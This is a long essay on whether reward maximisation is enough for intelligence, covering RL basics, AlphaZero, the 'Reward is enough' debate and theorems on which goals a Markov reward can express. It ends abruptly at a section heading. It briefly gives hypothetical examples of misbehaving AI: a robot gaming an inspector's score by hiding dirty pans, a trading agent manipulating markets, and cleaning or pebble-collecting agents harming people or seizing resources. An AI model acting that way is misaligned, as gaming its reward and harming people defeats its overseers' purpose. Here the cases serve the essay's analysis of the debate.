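# Is a reward signal enough? Reinforcement learning, real intelligence and deployed AI systems

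## Reinforcement learning and three claims about reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by letting it act, scoring the results with a number called the reward, and adjusting the system so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and chess, to teach robot arms to grip objects and, more recently, to shape the behaviour of chatbots. Some researchers hold that pursuing reward in a rich enough world is sufficient to produce intelligence. Others think that real environments are too messy, and real aims too many and too open-ended, for a single number to be enough.

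### The training loop

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) divide the problem into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. Even a robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, as does whatever computes the reward, because the agent cannot change them at will.

At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations, and is now usually a neural network. In Sutton and Barto's example, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office. It observes whether its battery is high or low, then chooses to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its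 battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

Searching with a low battery may bring in a can now and a rescue later, so the next reward is a poor guide to what the robot should do. RL therefore aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time. Where a task has no natural end that sum could grow without limit, and the usual remedy is to count later rewards for less, multiplying by a discount rate γ (a number between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay:

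G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Suppose the agent receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. If the 1 had come on the first step, the return would have been 1. If γ were 0, only the next reward would count and the return would be 0. As γ approaches 1, delay matters less. The return from any step is the next reward plus 0.9 times the return from the step after, so working backwards gives 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. The first action has a return of 0.81, even though its immediate reward was 0, because it led to a later reward.

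Many learning methods rest on that backward step. A program learning noughts and crosses, for example, can keep a table of its estimated chance of winning from every position, which RL researchers call a value function. All undecided positions start at 0.5. The program mostly plays the move with the best estimate, but occasionally plays a random one so that it can discover moves it has underrated. After each move, it shifts the estimate for the earlier position part of the way, say a tenth, towards the estimate for the later one. A win, worth 1, raises the position before it from 0.5 to 0.55. The next time the program passes through that position, the one before it rises from 0.5 to 0.505. Over many games, the final results change the estimates all the way back to the opening, although nobody has labelled any move as good or bad.

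### Prediction, imitation and reward

That absence of labels separates RL from the other two ways developers train large models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of human writing. In imitation, it learns to reproduce what a competent person did. Both give the model a target that somebody has already produced. In RL, the model makes its own attempt and gets a grade, but is not shown a better attempt. A grade carries much less information than a worked answer, but it does not limit the model to what a demonstrator could do.

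Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue for the second point in *Reward is enough*, a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind. They say that prediction helps a system make sense of its experience but gives it no principle for choosing actions. They also argue that imitation is limited, because a record of squirrels collecting nuts, however large, is unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester. These limits apply to prediction and imitation used in isolation, which is rare in practice. A chatbot is usually pretrained on text, then trained to imitate good answers, then trained with RL. A successful chatbot is therefore evidence that the combination works, and finding out how much the reward contributed takes further work.

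### Three claims that people run together

The *reward hypothesis* holds that we can think of everything we mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits it to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. The hypothesis does not imply anything about how hard any goal is to reach. It is well enough established in the field that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of its three dogmas.

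In the *reward-is-enough hypothesis*, Silver and colleagues propose that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, language and social skill, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". An agent has these abilities because they help it collect more reward in its environment. A footnote distinguishes this from the reward hypothesis. Silver and colleagues claim that the abilities would arise as the agent pursued some quite different goal, such as finding food, without being rewarded directly. They separate this from the fact that a designer can produce almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for instance by rewarding every grammatical sentence.

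Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error would develop intelligence in practice, though they expressly offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take. Herbert Roitblat complained in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the thesis is so vague as to be almost meaningless. He has a point about "can be understood as", since with some ingenuity one can describe nearly any ability as serving some reward. The conjecture is less open to this complaint because people can test it by building such agents.

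The *practical claim*, which often accompanies the other two, is that developers can train a system fit for deployment by reward alone. For some systems this is easy to believe. Sutton and Barto describe a controller that sets the temperature and stirring rate for a vat of bacteria, and its reward is the rate at which the vat produces a useful chemical. The dispute is about cars, assistants and chatbots. For these systems, the 2021 hypothesis leaves most engineering questions open, and *What's Next if Reward is Enough?* (2023) lists several: which learning algorithm to use, what the reward function should look like, and how the agent can generalise quickly to new tasks.

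People have a respectable reason for sliding from one claim to the next. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that if we accept both the reward hypothesis and the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, then solving RL is sufficient for building AI. But "solving RL" here means being able to maximise any reward in any environment. Nobody has a method that can do this, and the inference doesn't show how to find one.

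One of these claims can be true while another is false. If some human goals can't be expressed as a number, the reward hypothesis is false. But a creature pursuing a goal that can be, such as avoiding hunger, might still need language and planning, so the reward-is-enough hypothesis could be true. The reverse is also possible. A number might be able to express every goal, while people have grammar only because they inherit a specialised faculty for it, one that serves no reward and that no pursuit of reward would have produced. Even if both hypotheses were true, the practical claim could fail for a household robot that needed a thousand years of damaging mistakes to learn. And the bacteria controller could work in a factory even if both hypotheses were false.

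Whether reinforcement can explain grammar is an old dispute. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), the psychologist B. F. Skinner treated speech as behaviour shaped and maintained by its consequences, much as food shapes a rat's lever-pressing. By the B. F. Skinner Foundation's (2014) definition, speech differs from other behaviour because it acts on the world through another person, so its reinforcement is indirect: a child says "water" and a parent fetches it. Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, attacked this account and meant his criticism to apply to behaviourist theories of the higher mental processes in general. Lecture notes from HBCSE, an Indian centre for science education, list his main objections. "Stimulus" and "reinforcement" lose their definite laboratory meaning when applied to talk, since people say "Moscow" with no Moscow in front of them, and almost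 every sentence is a new combination of words. Chomsky wanted to know what built-in structure a learner must have to arrive at a grammar from the data available. Catania, in *An orderly arrangement of well known facts*, recalls a 1970 reply by MacCorquodale, who defended Skinner by arguing that Chomsky's review was not really of Skinner's book. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, revives the criticism against Silver and colleagues, whose position he thinks overlaps substantially with radical behaviourism. They had already noted their debt to behaviourism and one difference from it: RL allows an agent to construct and use internal state, so it can act on what it remembers instead of on whatever is in front of it. This explains how an agent could talk about Moscow without seeing it, but not how much structure must be in place before learning starts. Silver and colleagues grant that some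 knowledge must be innate, put there by evolution in animals and by design in machines.

### "Too complex" for a reward

Sceptics about reward usually have deployed systems in mind, and one can set out their argument like this:

Premise 1: Deployed systems meet messy environments, serve several objectives at once and take on open-ended tasks.

Premise 2: A simple reward signal captures none of these fully.

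Conclusion: Training such systems takes something more than a reward signal.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Silver and colleagues depend on at least the part that says the world is messy. Their squirrel needs skilful paws and a good memory because nuts, branches and weather vary so much, and the reward (less hunger) can stay simple because the world is complicated. A reward can be useful without describing the environment. Sutton and Barto say the designer uses the reward to convey what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it.

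So the argument depends mainly on the second premise, which people generally defend by calling the task "too complex" for a number. That phrase has at least three meanings.

Another objection is that some goals are too complex to state as a reward, because no single number ranks outcomes as the goal does. Somebody may care about both justice and mercy but have no view on how much of one to give up for the other. A single number cannot represent this, because it always ranks one outcome above the other or makes them equal. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate claim to prove that several classes of task, including those with multiple objectives, cannot be expressed by a single-number reward that depends only on the latest step. Silver and colleagues maintain that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to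 them, establishes that they mean a single number before arguing against their view. Bowling and colleagues conclude that the reward hypothesis holds only for goals that meet certain conditions. If the objection succeeds, it refutes the reward hypothesis as a claim about *all* goals. The reward-is-enough hypothesis can survive it, since that needs only some suitable goals to be expressible.

*Too complex to specify in practice.* A suitable reward exists, but the designers cannot write it down. Even toy problems show the difficulty. Sutton and Barto set an exercise in which a designer gives a maze robot 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and then finds that the robot is not improving. An escape after ten thousand steps earns the same total reward as an escape after ten. Either a penalty of 1 for every step or a discount would fix this. With a discount factor of 0.9,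 escaping on the third step is worth 0.81 and on the tenth about 0.39.

When a goal is hard to define, the designer can have people supply the reward. Silver and colleagues suggest thumbs-up buttons and questionnaires for "I'll know it when I see it" goals, and the cleanliness score of their imaginary kitchen robot comes from occasional human inspection. That score depends on what the inspector notices, so a robot that shoved the dirty pans into a cupboard before each inspection could score as well as one that washed them. This would be a case of reward hacking, which means gaining a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

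*Too complex to learn from.* Here the reward has been written down correctly, but it carries too little information. Imagine a lock with twenty switches and a reward of 1 when all of them are set correctly. There are 1,048,576 settings, and one with nineteen switches correct earns the same 0 as one with none correct. Silver and colleagues discuss this worry as whether the reward signal is "too impoverished". They answer that an agent can learn from a great deal besides the reward, by building value estimates like those in the noughts-and-crosses table, predicting its future observations and planning with the predictions, or watching other agents. This would not help with the lock, but most of the world gives partial feedback, such as a door that opens halfway, even when there is no reward for it.

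If that answer is right, part of the disagreement over "something more" is about wording. A system can draw on many sources of information while its training maximises only reward. Silver and colleagues therefore already allow the model of the world that a sceptic might ask for, but they don't allow a second objective that can't be traded off against reward at a fixed rate.

When a reward carries too little information, the obvious fix is to reward partial progress, but this brings back the specification problem. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, because it might find a way to take pieces and still lose the game. They advise putting prior knowledge in the agent's initial policy or value function instead. A language model pretrained on human text is such an initial policy. When RL begins, the model can already write sentences and make plausible attempts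 at a problem, and some of those attempts earn a reward that random typing would almost never earn.

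## AlphaZero and the argument that reward is enough

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the laboratory DeepMind, began with random moves and saw no human games. Its reward was 0 on every move until the game ended, then +1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a draw, which chess and shogi allow. (Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces change sides and can return to the board.) Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that one algorithm learned from this reward to beat the strongest programs they could find at all three games. AlphaZero was the leading example in *Reward is enough*, which Silver and colleagues published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* (volume 299, article 103535) in 2021.

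### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for every possible move, which is a guess about which moves are worth examining. It also outputs a value, a number between −1 and +1 that predicts how the game will end. Before training, the network's parameters are random and both outputs are useless.

The search is called Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, the program runs simulations from the current position on an imaginary copy of the board. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, moves that have led to good values, and moves it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and this value counts for or against the moves that led there. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*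 (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the preprint that preceded the 2018 paper, reports that the program ran 800 simulations per move during training. The program then picked a move at random, with probability proportional to how often the simulations had visited it. In matches it takes the most visited move.

The program plays both sides of every training game in this way, which is why researchers call it self-play. Once the game is over, each position in it becomes a training example with two targets. The network's move probabilities p should match π, the share of the visits that each move received. Its value v should match the final result z, as seen by the player whose turn it was. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

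loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the moves, and the last term, with its constant c, discourages large parameters.

Suppose the search's 800 visits were split 600, 150 and 50 among three moves, so that π is 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, while the network's probabilities were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the middle term is about 1.13, and it would fall to about 0.70 if the network matched the search exactly. If the network also predicted a value of 0.2 and the player won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Training will therefore raise the network's probability for the first move and its predicted value for the position.

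This works because the search looks ahead, so it usually evaluates moves better than the network does alone. The network learns to produce roughly the same result as 800 simulations in a single step, and the next search starts from those better guesses. The results of the games keep the training directed at winning, because without them the network and the search could converge on the same moves and still play terrible chess.

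The noughts-and-crosses program shifted its estimate for each position towards its estimate for the next one. AlphaZero shifts the value of every position towards the final result, so a position where a player moves well still gets a target of −1 if that player later blunders and loses. Only averaging over very many games corrects for this.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, always for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions.

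| Game | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier program | Match after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 2 hours (Elmo) | won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 13 days | 30 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were recent world champions among chess and shogi programs, and the two Go programs were DeepMind's own. Strong chess programs mostly draw with each other, so losing to AlphaZero by 155 wins to 6 was a heavy defeat for Stockfish. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second to AlphaZero's 60,000, and AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. AlphaZero trained on chess for only nine hours, but it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games, 44 million of them according to the preprint.

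AlphaZero learned to do many things that nobody had specifically rewarded. It discovered the common human chess openings on its own. In several games against Stockfish, it sacrificed pieces for a long-term advantage, which a program rewarded for capturing pieces would have been unlikely to learn. AlphaZero also didn't use the rules for evaluating positions that earlier chess programs relied on, which human experts had refined over decades.

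### What the game supplied

In their preprint, Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of the games that AlphaZero did start with. The largest item is a perfect copy of the rules. The program used them to work out which position follows from any move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. The designers also set the probability of illegal moves to zero, so the program never had to consider them. All 800 simulations depend on this knowledge. A robot about to lift a greasy pan by its handle has no exact copy of the kitchen in which to try the lift 800 times first.

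A program can also lose a board game millions of times without breaking anything. Each loss uses a little computing time, and the next game starts from the same position.

Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength. If AlphaZero had started by playing Stockfish, it would presumably have lost every game, and it could not have learned which moves were better from a reward that was always −1. The twenty-switch lock has the same problem, since nearly every setting earns 0. When the program plays itself, some games have a winner even while both sides are playing badly, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner.

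Winning is the only objective, so nobody has to weigh it against other goals. The rules determine who has won, and the program can get the +1 only by winning, which leaves no room for reward hacking. The designers still had to make a small decision about the reward. They stopped very long games of chess and shogi and counted them as draws.

People can express the goal of a board game as a number, and a system can learn from that number. It would be hard to find a more favourable case for the argument that reward is enough. Although the same algorithm works for all three games, Aske Plaat points out in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

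### From Go to pebbles

The 2021 argument starts from the observation that achieving even a simple goal in the natural world takes many abilities. To be less hungry, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, choose where to bury them and remember the places later. It may also have to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. The squirrel gets no separate reward for remembering, but it goes hungry if it forgets.

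Silver and colleagues infer that in such environments "any behaviour that maximises reward must necessarily exhibit those abilities". In their example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness must tell dirty utensils from clean ones and handle them without dropping them. To do very well, it would also follow conversations to predict the next mess, and it would encourage young children to make less mess.

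"Reward is enough" argues that treating abilities as results of maximising reward explains more than giving each ability its own objective. If we train a system to label pictures of crocodiles and logs, we learn what the ability to tell them apart does. If an animal develops that ability because it would otherwise be eaten, we also learn why the ability exists, and why a mistake matters more when the animal is swimming than when it is walking. This view also deals with the problem of combining abilities. Go researchers used to work on openings, shape, tactics and endgames with different methods, which were very hard to combine. AlphaZero was trained to win, and the abilities it developed already worked together.

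Silver and colleagues then argue that the choice of reward may hardly matter. Their example is a trivial reward, +1 for each round pebble collected. An agent could earn some reward by learning to recognise pebbles and walking to a beach. It could earn more if it understood how tides move pebbles, used vehicles, or persuaded people to help. Eventually it might quarry stone and shape its own pebbles, invent new technology, or found a corporation.

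As with the squirrel, the complexity is in the world. The agent needs to understand tides and company law only because they affect the supply of pebbles. If the same agent, with the same reward, were in an empty room with a button that releases a round pebble, it would only need to learn to press the button. A critic therefore has to show that the world does not require the abilities, or that the agent would not acquire them.

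Silver and colleagues also argue that an agent must learn because not everything it needs to know can be built in. An early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might later have faced locusts, war or blindness. No agent can store the knowledge that every possible life would require, so it has to learn what its own life requires. Some knowledge must still be innate, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn how.

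The argument so far concerns behaviour that *maximises* reward, but an agent that learns by trial and error may never arrive at such behaviour. A pebble collector that has found one good beach might comb it for ever, because its first attempts at quarrying would bring in fewer pebbles than another walk along the shore. Silver and colleagues accept that the speed and extent of learning depend on the environment, the algorithm and the assumptions built into the agent, and that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They therefore offer their claim about trial and error only as a conjecture, with no guarantee about the experience needed.

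AlphaZero supports this conjecture less than it seems to. The argument depends on a rich world, which usually lacks the conditions that made AlphaZero's learning feasible. A kitchen robot that received one cleanliness score a day would need about 120,000 years to collect as many final scores as AlphaZero did in chess. Ten thousand robots, each in its own kitchen and starting from random movements, would need twelve years even if they shared what they learned. Better algorithms may need far less experience, but AlphaZero is not evidence that they do.

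Silver and colleagues also have evidence from outside board games. Agents that maximised their score in Atari video games learned to recognise objects and navigate. Robot arms rewarded for successful grips learned to separate an object from its neighbours and to adjust their hold. Silver and colleagues describe all these examples as far narrower than the environments that animals face.

### One number, pursued without limit

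In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Peter Vamplew and eleven co-authors accept that reward can drive learning but object to reducing it to a single number. They agree with the hypothesis about knowledge and imitation, and accept that maximising a single number can produce some form of language. But people use language for several conflicting purposes, for example when someone wants to persuade a friend without losing the friend's trust. Vamplew and his co-authors think such sophisticated use is much more likely to come from an agent that keeps its objectives separate, as a list of numbers.

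"Reward is enough" (2021) replies that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, though whether it can represent *every* reasonable combination is a mathematical question. The example of trust can also be answered more simply, because an agent maximises its return over a long period and a friend it has deceived will be less helpful next year. The return therefore already reflects the loss of trust, unless the agent discounts the future so heavily that next year hardly counts.

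Their point about flexibility is harder to answer. Suppose the owners of the kitchen robot start to worry about their water bill. If the robot was trained on a score that mixes cleanliness and water use in fixed proportions, it has learned only about that mixture and must be retrained. A robot that received separate scores for cleanliness and water use could have prepared policies for several mixtures in advance. A defender could reply that the designers might let the robot observe the price of water and train it under many prices. This would probably work for changes the designers had thought of. But the defender would also be conceding much of what Vamplew and his co-authors want, since somebody has to separate the objectives before the price can vary.

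They also object that the unrestricted pursuit of one number is dangerous. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources to make paperclips. A more ordinary example is a program that trades a household's home-generated electricity. It might learn to profit by manipulating the market or submitting bluff bids, at the expense of the household's neighbours. Silver and colleagues count bluffing among the social abilities that reward would produce, so the two sides agree about what such an agent might do.

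This is an objection to building the agent, not to the hypothesis. If an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles took over the world's quarries, that would be strong evidence that reward is enough for intelligence. Vamplew and his co-authors recognise this, and argue that the approach would be undesirable even if it worked. The 2021 paper offers no answer on safety and doesn't suggest which reward would be safe to maximise.

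They propose giving the agent several objectives, including safety, and having overseers review its choices and adjust the balance between them. This makes it easier to find out afterwards which trade-off went wrong. But a list of objectives can leave out something that matters, just as a single score can, and they acknowledge that their scheme may fail to control a system much more intelligent than its overseers.

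### Whether the thesis explains anything

Glukhov uses the kitchen robot example to argue against the claim that reward is enough. A robot that maximised cleanliness might destroy every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, its designers would have to impose constraints from outside, since nobody can let a robot learn by trial and error that killing is wrong. They would also have to recheck those constraints whenever the family gained a child or a pet.

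One can answer that the reward should include the constraints, with a large penalty for harming anyone. Glukhov agrees that this is possible, but says that the intelligence then comes partly from the person who wrote the penalties. I think he is right to reject the practical claim that reward alone can produce a household robot fit for use, but that his objection does little to refute the hypothesis about intelligence, because a robot would need a good deal of perception and planning to get rid of a family.

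The example does weaken one step of the argument, though. Silver and colleagues expected that keeping a kitchen clean would require conversation and skill with children, but Glukhov's robot does it without either. A robot could also do it by locking the kitchen door. A rich environment offers many ways to earn a reward, and the agent needs only the abilities that the most rewarding one requires. Organisms can do well in the natural world without intelligence, too. Glukhov notes that plants have more total mass than any other kind of organism. Silver and colleagues can fairly reply that they predicted different forms of intelligence from different rewards and bodies, but this makes it harder to say in advance which abilities a given reward will produce.

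Glukhov complains more broadly that reward explains behaviour only after the fact. Economists once described people as maximising wealth, but a typical innovator can expect to gain little or even to lose slightly. We can make the theory fit by adding "calling" and "personal fulfillment" to the innovator's reward. But if we can add whatever a person turns out to pursue, no behaviour could contradict the theory.

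In his TechTalks essay, Roitblat calls the thesis circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the pursuit of reward. Roitblat compares this reasoning to that of a Molière character who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

Roitblat's charge of circularity is fair if "intelligence" means only success at getting reward. The more specific claim, that pursuing a single reward produces separate abilities such as memory or planning, is not circular, because it could turn out to be false. AlphaZero is a useful example because its designers fixed the reward before training, so nobody had to infer it afterwards, and abilities such as keeping the king safe appeared without any reward of their own. With the squirrel, we start from the behaviour and infer a reward that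 would explain it, so Roitblat's criticism is much stronger there.

He also argues that reward can only select among alternatives that something else has supplied. A mouse thrown into a cave, for example, does not learn to fly like a bat. He says AlphaZero's designers supplied its alternatives, so the program did not have to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that it could not throw the board on the floor. They also gave it the tree search. He sees no evidence that the same program could learn Monopoly.

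Silver, Hubert and colleagues said that AlphaZero learned *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, by which they meant without human knowledge or data specific to the game beyond its rules. The claim is true by that definition, though not by Roitblat's. He is right that people turned chess into a problem the program could handle. But although they supplied the individual moves, the program found its own ways of combining them into openings and sacrifices. For a deployed system, the work Roitblat describes may be most of the job, because an engineer building a kitchen robot, for example, has no ready-made list of legal moves.

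Glukhov goes further and doubts that optimising a reward could ever produce an invention. His example is correcting errors in messages. By trial and error, an agent might learn that sending a message several times helps, and might find the best number of repeats. He does not believe it could discover block codes, which attach a short summary to each block of data so that the receiver can repair damage with little extra data. He also thinks AlphaZero differs only in degree from a set of matchboxes that learns a six-pawn game by recording which moves tend to win.

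The matchboxes, however, need an entry for every position, and chess has too many positions for any machine to store. AlphaZero has to evaluate positions it has never encountered, which the matchboxes cannot do. Glukhov does not prove that an agent could not find block codes, and a reward for efficient, accurate transmission would at least favour them. He may still be right that an agent starting from random attempts would take impossibly long to find one.

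### Whether reward is still alone

The remaining worry is that the reward signal contains too little information to learn from. Silver and colleagues answered that an agent can also learn from other things, and AlphaZero suggests how much they matter. A chess game has three possible results, so each result carries at most about 1.6 bits. The results of all 44 million training games come to less than 9 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. The training steps used about 2.9 billion examples, and for each one the search supplied a target for every legal move.

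AlphaZero computed those search targets without a teacher, using the rules, its own value estimates and the definition of a win. Reward was therefore still its only objective but far from its only source of information, because the program could not have run any simulations without the rules.

Outside games, an agent usually has to learn a world model, a substitute for the rules that predicts what will happen after each action. Training compares the model's predictions with what actually happened and involves no reward, though the agent may still choose every action to gain reward. The 2021 hypothesis that "reward is enough" is therefore consistent with a system that gets nearly all its knowledge from prediction, and it doesn't give engineers a reason to leave prediction out.

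Removing an aid shows whether a system needs it, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues did this on a small scale. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change what the position means, and AlphaGo Zero had used this symmetry to turn each training example into eight. AlphaZero trained without the extra examples and still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

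## Which goals can be written as a single number

AlphaZero was trained to win at chess, a goal that is easy to express as a single number. The designers of an autonomous taxi want it to be safe, punctual and economical with its battery, and it isn't obvious that any single score ranks its journeys as they would. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues work out exactly which conditions a goal must meet to be expressed as a reward.

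They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does, in order. Because the world is partly random, choosing a policy means choosing a lottery over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point onwards, the person with the goal always prefers its lottery to the other's.

### Five axioms

The first four conditions are the axioms of rational choice that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Suppose the taxi's owner is comparing trips that arrive on time, trips that arrive ten minutes late and trips that end in a breakdown.

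1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, she prefers one or finds them equally good. She must have a view, for example, on whether ten minutes' delay is worse than using an extra tenth of the battery.
2. Transitivity: her preferences don't run in a circle. If she prefers punctual trips to late ones and late ones to breakdowns, she prefers punctual trips to breakdowns.
3. Independence: adding the same risk to both options doesn't change which she prefers. If she prefers a punctual trip to a late one, she still does when either has a 30% chance of ending in a breakdown instead.
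4. Continuity: every middling option has a break-even point. At some risk of a breakdown, perhaps 2%, an otherwise punctual trip is exactly as good to her as one that is certain to be late.

If all four axioms hold, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees that each history can be assigned a number u, its utility, such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. After each step, the designer can give the agent a reward equal to the change in the utility of the history so far, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. So the first four axioms are enough to give a reward, but it may depend on everything that has happened since the beginning.

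Most RL algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, but some rewards also depend on earlier steps. Suppose a listener values hearing a certain jazz track at 5, a blues track at 4 and any repeat at 0. A music player's reward for playing the jazz track is then 5 the first time and 0 after that. After a thousand songs, the player needs a record of all thousand to calculate the next reward.

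The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, rules out goals like the listener's. Take any two histories A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires that

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. The extra step may make the difference between A and B matter less, but it must shrink every such difference in the same proportion and can't reverse any of them. At the start, the jazz track beats the blues track by 1. Once the jazz track has played, the blues track beats it by 4, and no factor between 0 and 1 turns 1 into −4.

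Rearranging the equation shows why the axiom is enough. It makes u(tA) − γ(t)u(A) equal to u(tB) − γ(t)u(B), so this quantity is the same whatever follows t, and it can serve as the reward r(t):

u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This is the familiar return, worked out backwards, except that the discount can differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies all five axioms. They call this result the Markov Reward Theorem.

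Anyone who writes down a Markov reward therefore assumes that the goal satisfies all five axioms, usually without checking them. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues object to this habit. They would drop the other two dogmas, which are studying environments more than agents and treating learning as a search for a solution after which the agent can stop. On reward, they only ask researchers to know what they are giving up and to stay open to other ways of describing goals.

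### Two rooms and two buttons

In the 2021 paper *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learner, Bob, and can convey it only through a reward. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that the halfway point in under twenty". For each kind of task, they found examples that no Markov reward can express.

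One example needs only two states and two actions. A robot moves back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and presses one button per visit. Its task is to press a different colour in each room. A Markov reward gives *a* for red and *b* for blue in the first room, and *c* for red and *d* for blue in the second. The two acceptable policies receive *a* + *d* and *b* + *c* per round trip, and the two unacceptable ones receive *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. The totals in each pair add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the acceptable policies can't both beat the unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it scales *c* and *d* equally.

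Tasks that no reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues built small environments, typically with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and used a linear program to search for a reward that expressed each set. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by any reward, and this happened more often as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both. Alice may therefore need to know which environment Bob will act in before she can write his reward.

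Alice could settle for rewarding only red in the first room and blue in the second. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any single policy that is deterministic and ignores the past is optimal under some Markov reward. They think making one policy optimal is too easy a test. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

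### Weighted sums and coin tosses

Skalse and Abate therefore require the reward to reproduce a goal's whole ranking of policies. They prove that a Markov reward can meet this test for a goal with several objectives only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of them. The weighted combinations of objectives that Silver and colleagues had in mind in 2021 are therefore the only kind a Markov reward can represent. The economist John Harsanyi had similarly proved that, under certain assumptions, a society's welfare must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

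Suppose three policies are available, with these scores on two objectives:

| Policy | Scores | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Worse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | (10, 0) | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Second specialist | (0, 10) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Compromise | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the weights add up to 1, one of them is at least 0.5, so one of the specialists always gets at least 5, while the compromise always gets 4. No weighting selects the compromise, although a user who cares about the worse of the two scores would choose it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew et al.) gives this as a reason for keeping objectives separate.

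Suppose the agent tosses a coin before each run and follows the first specialist on heads and the second on tails. It averages (5, 5), which beats the compromise on both objectives. This helps a user who cares about averages. For example, a robot that tosses a coin each night to choose between cleaning the kitchen and the bathroom will keep both fairly clean over a month. But the coin doesn't help a user who cares about each run, because every run still scores 0 on one objective. If the objectives are safety and punctuality, a taxi that follows the coin will drive recklessly on half its trips and arrive very late on the rest.

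Even for the user who cares about averages, a weighted sum can make the coin toss tie for best but can't make it the only best choice. With equal weights, the coin toss earns 5, but so does following the first specialist every time, so the agent has no reason to prefer the coin toss. With any other weights, always following one of the specialists earns more than tossing the coin.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another, and the Pareto front is the set of such policies. A common defence of linear weighting is that it can reach every point on the front once policies may choose at random, and *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof of this. This is correct, but the points reached include policies that only tie for the highest weighted score, as in the example above. The coin toss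 generalises to goals that aren't weighted sums. In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the best policy for such a goal is a mixture of at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives.

### Risk and keeping options open

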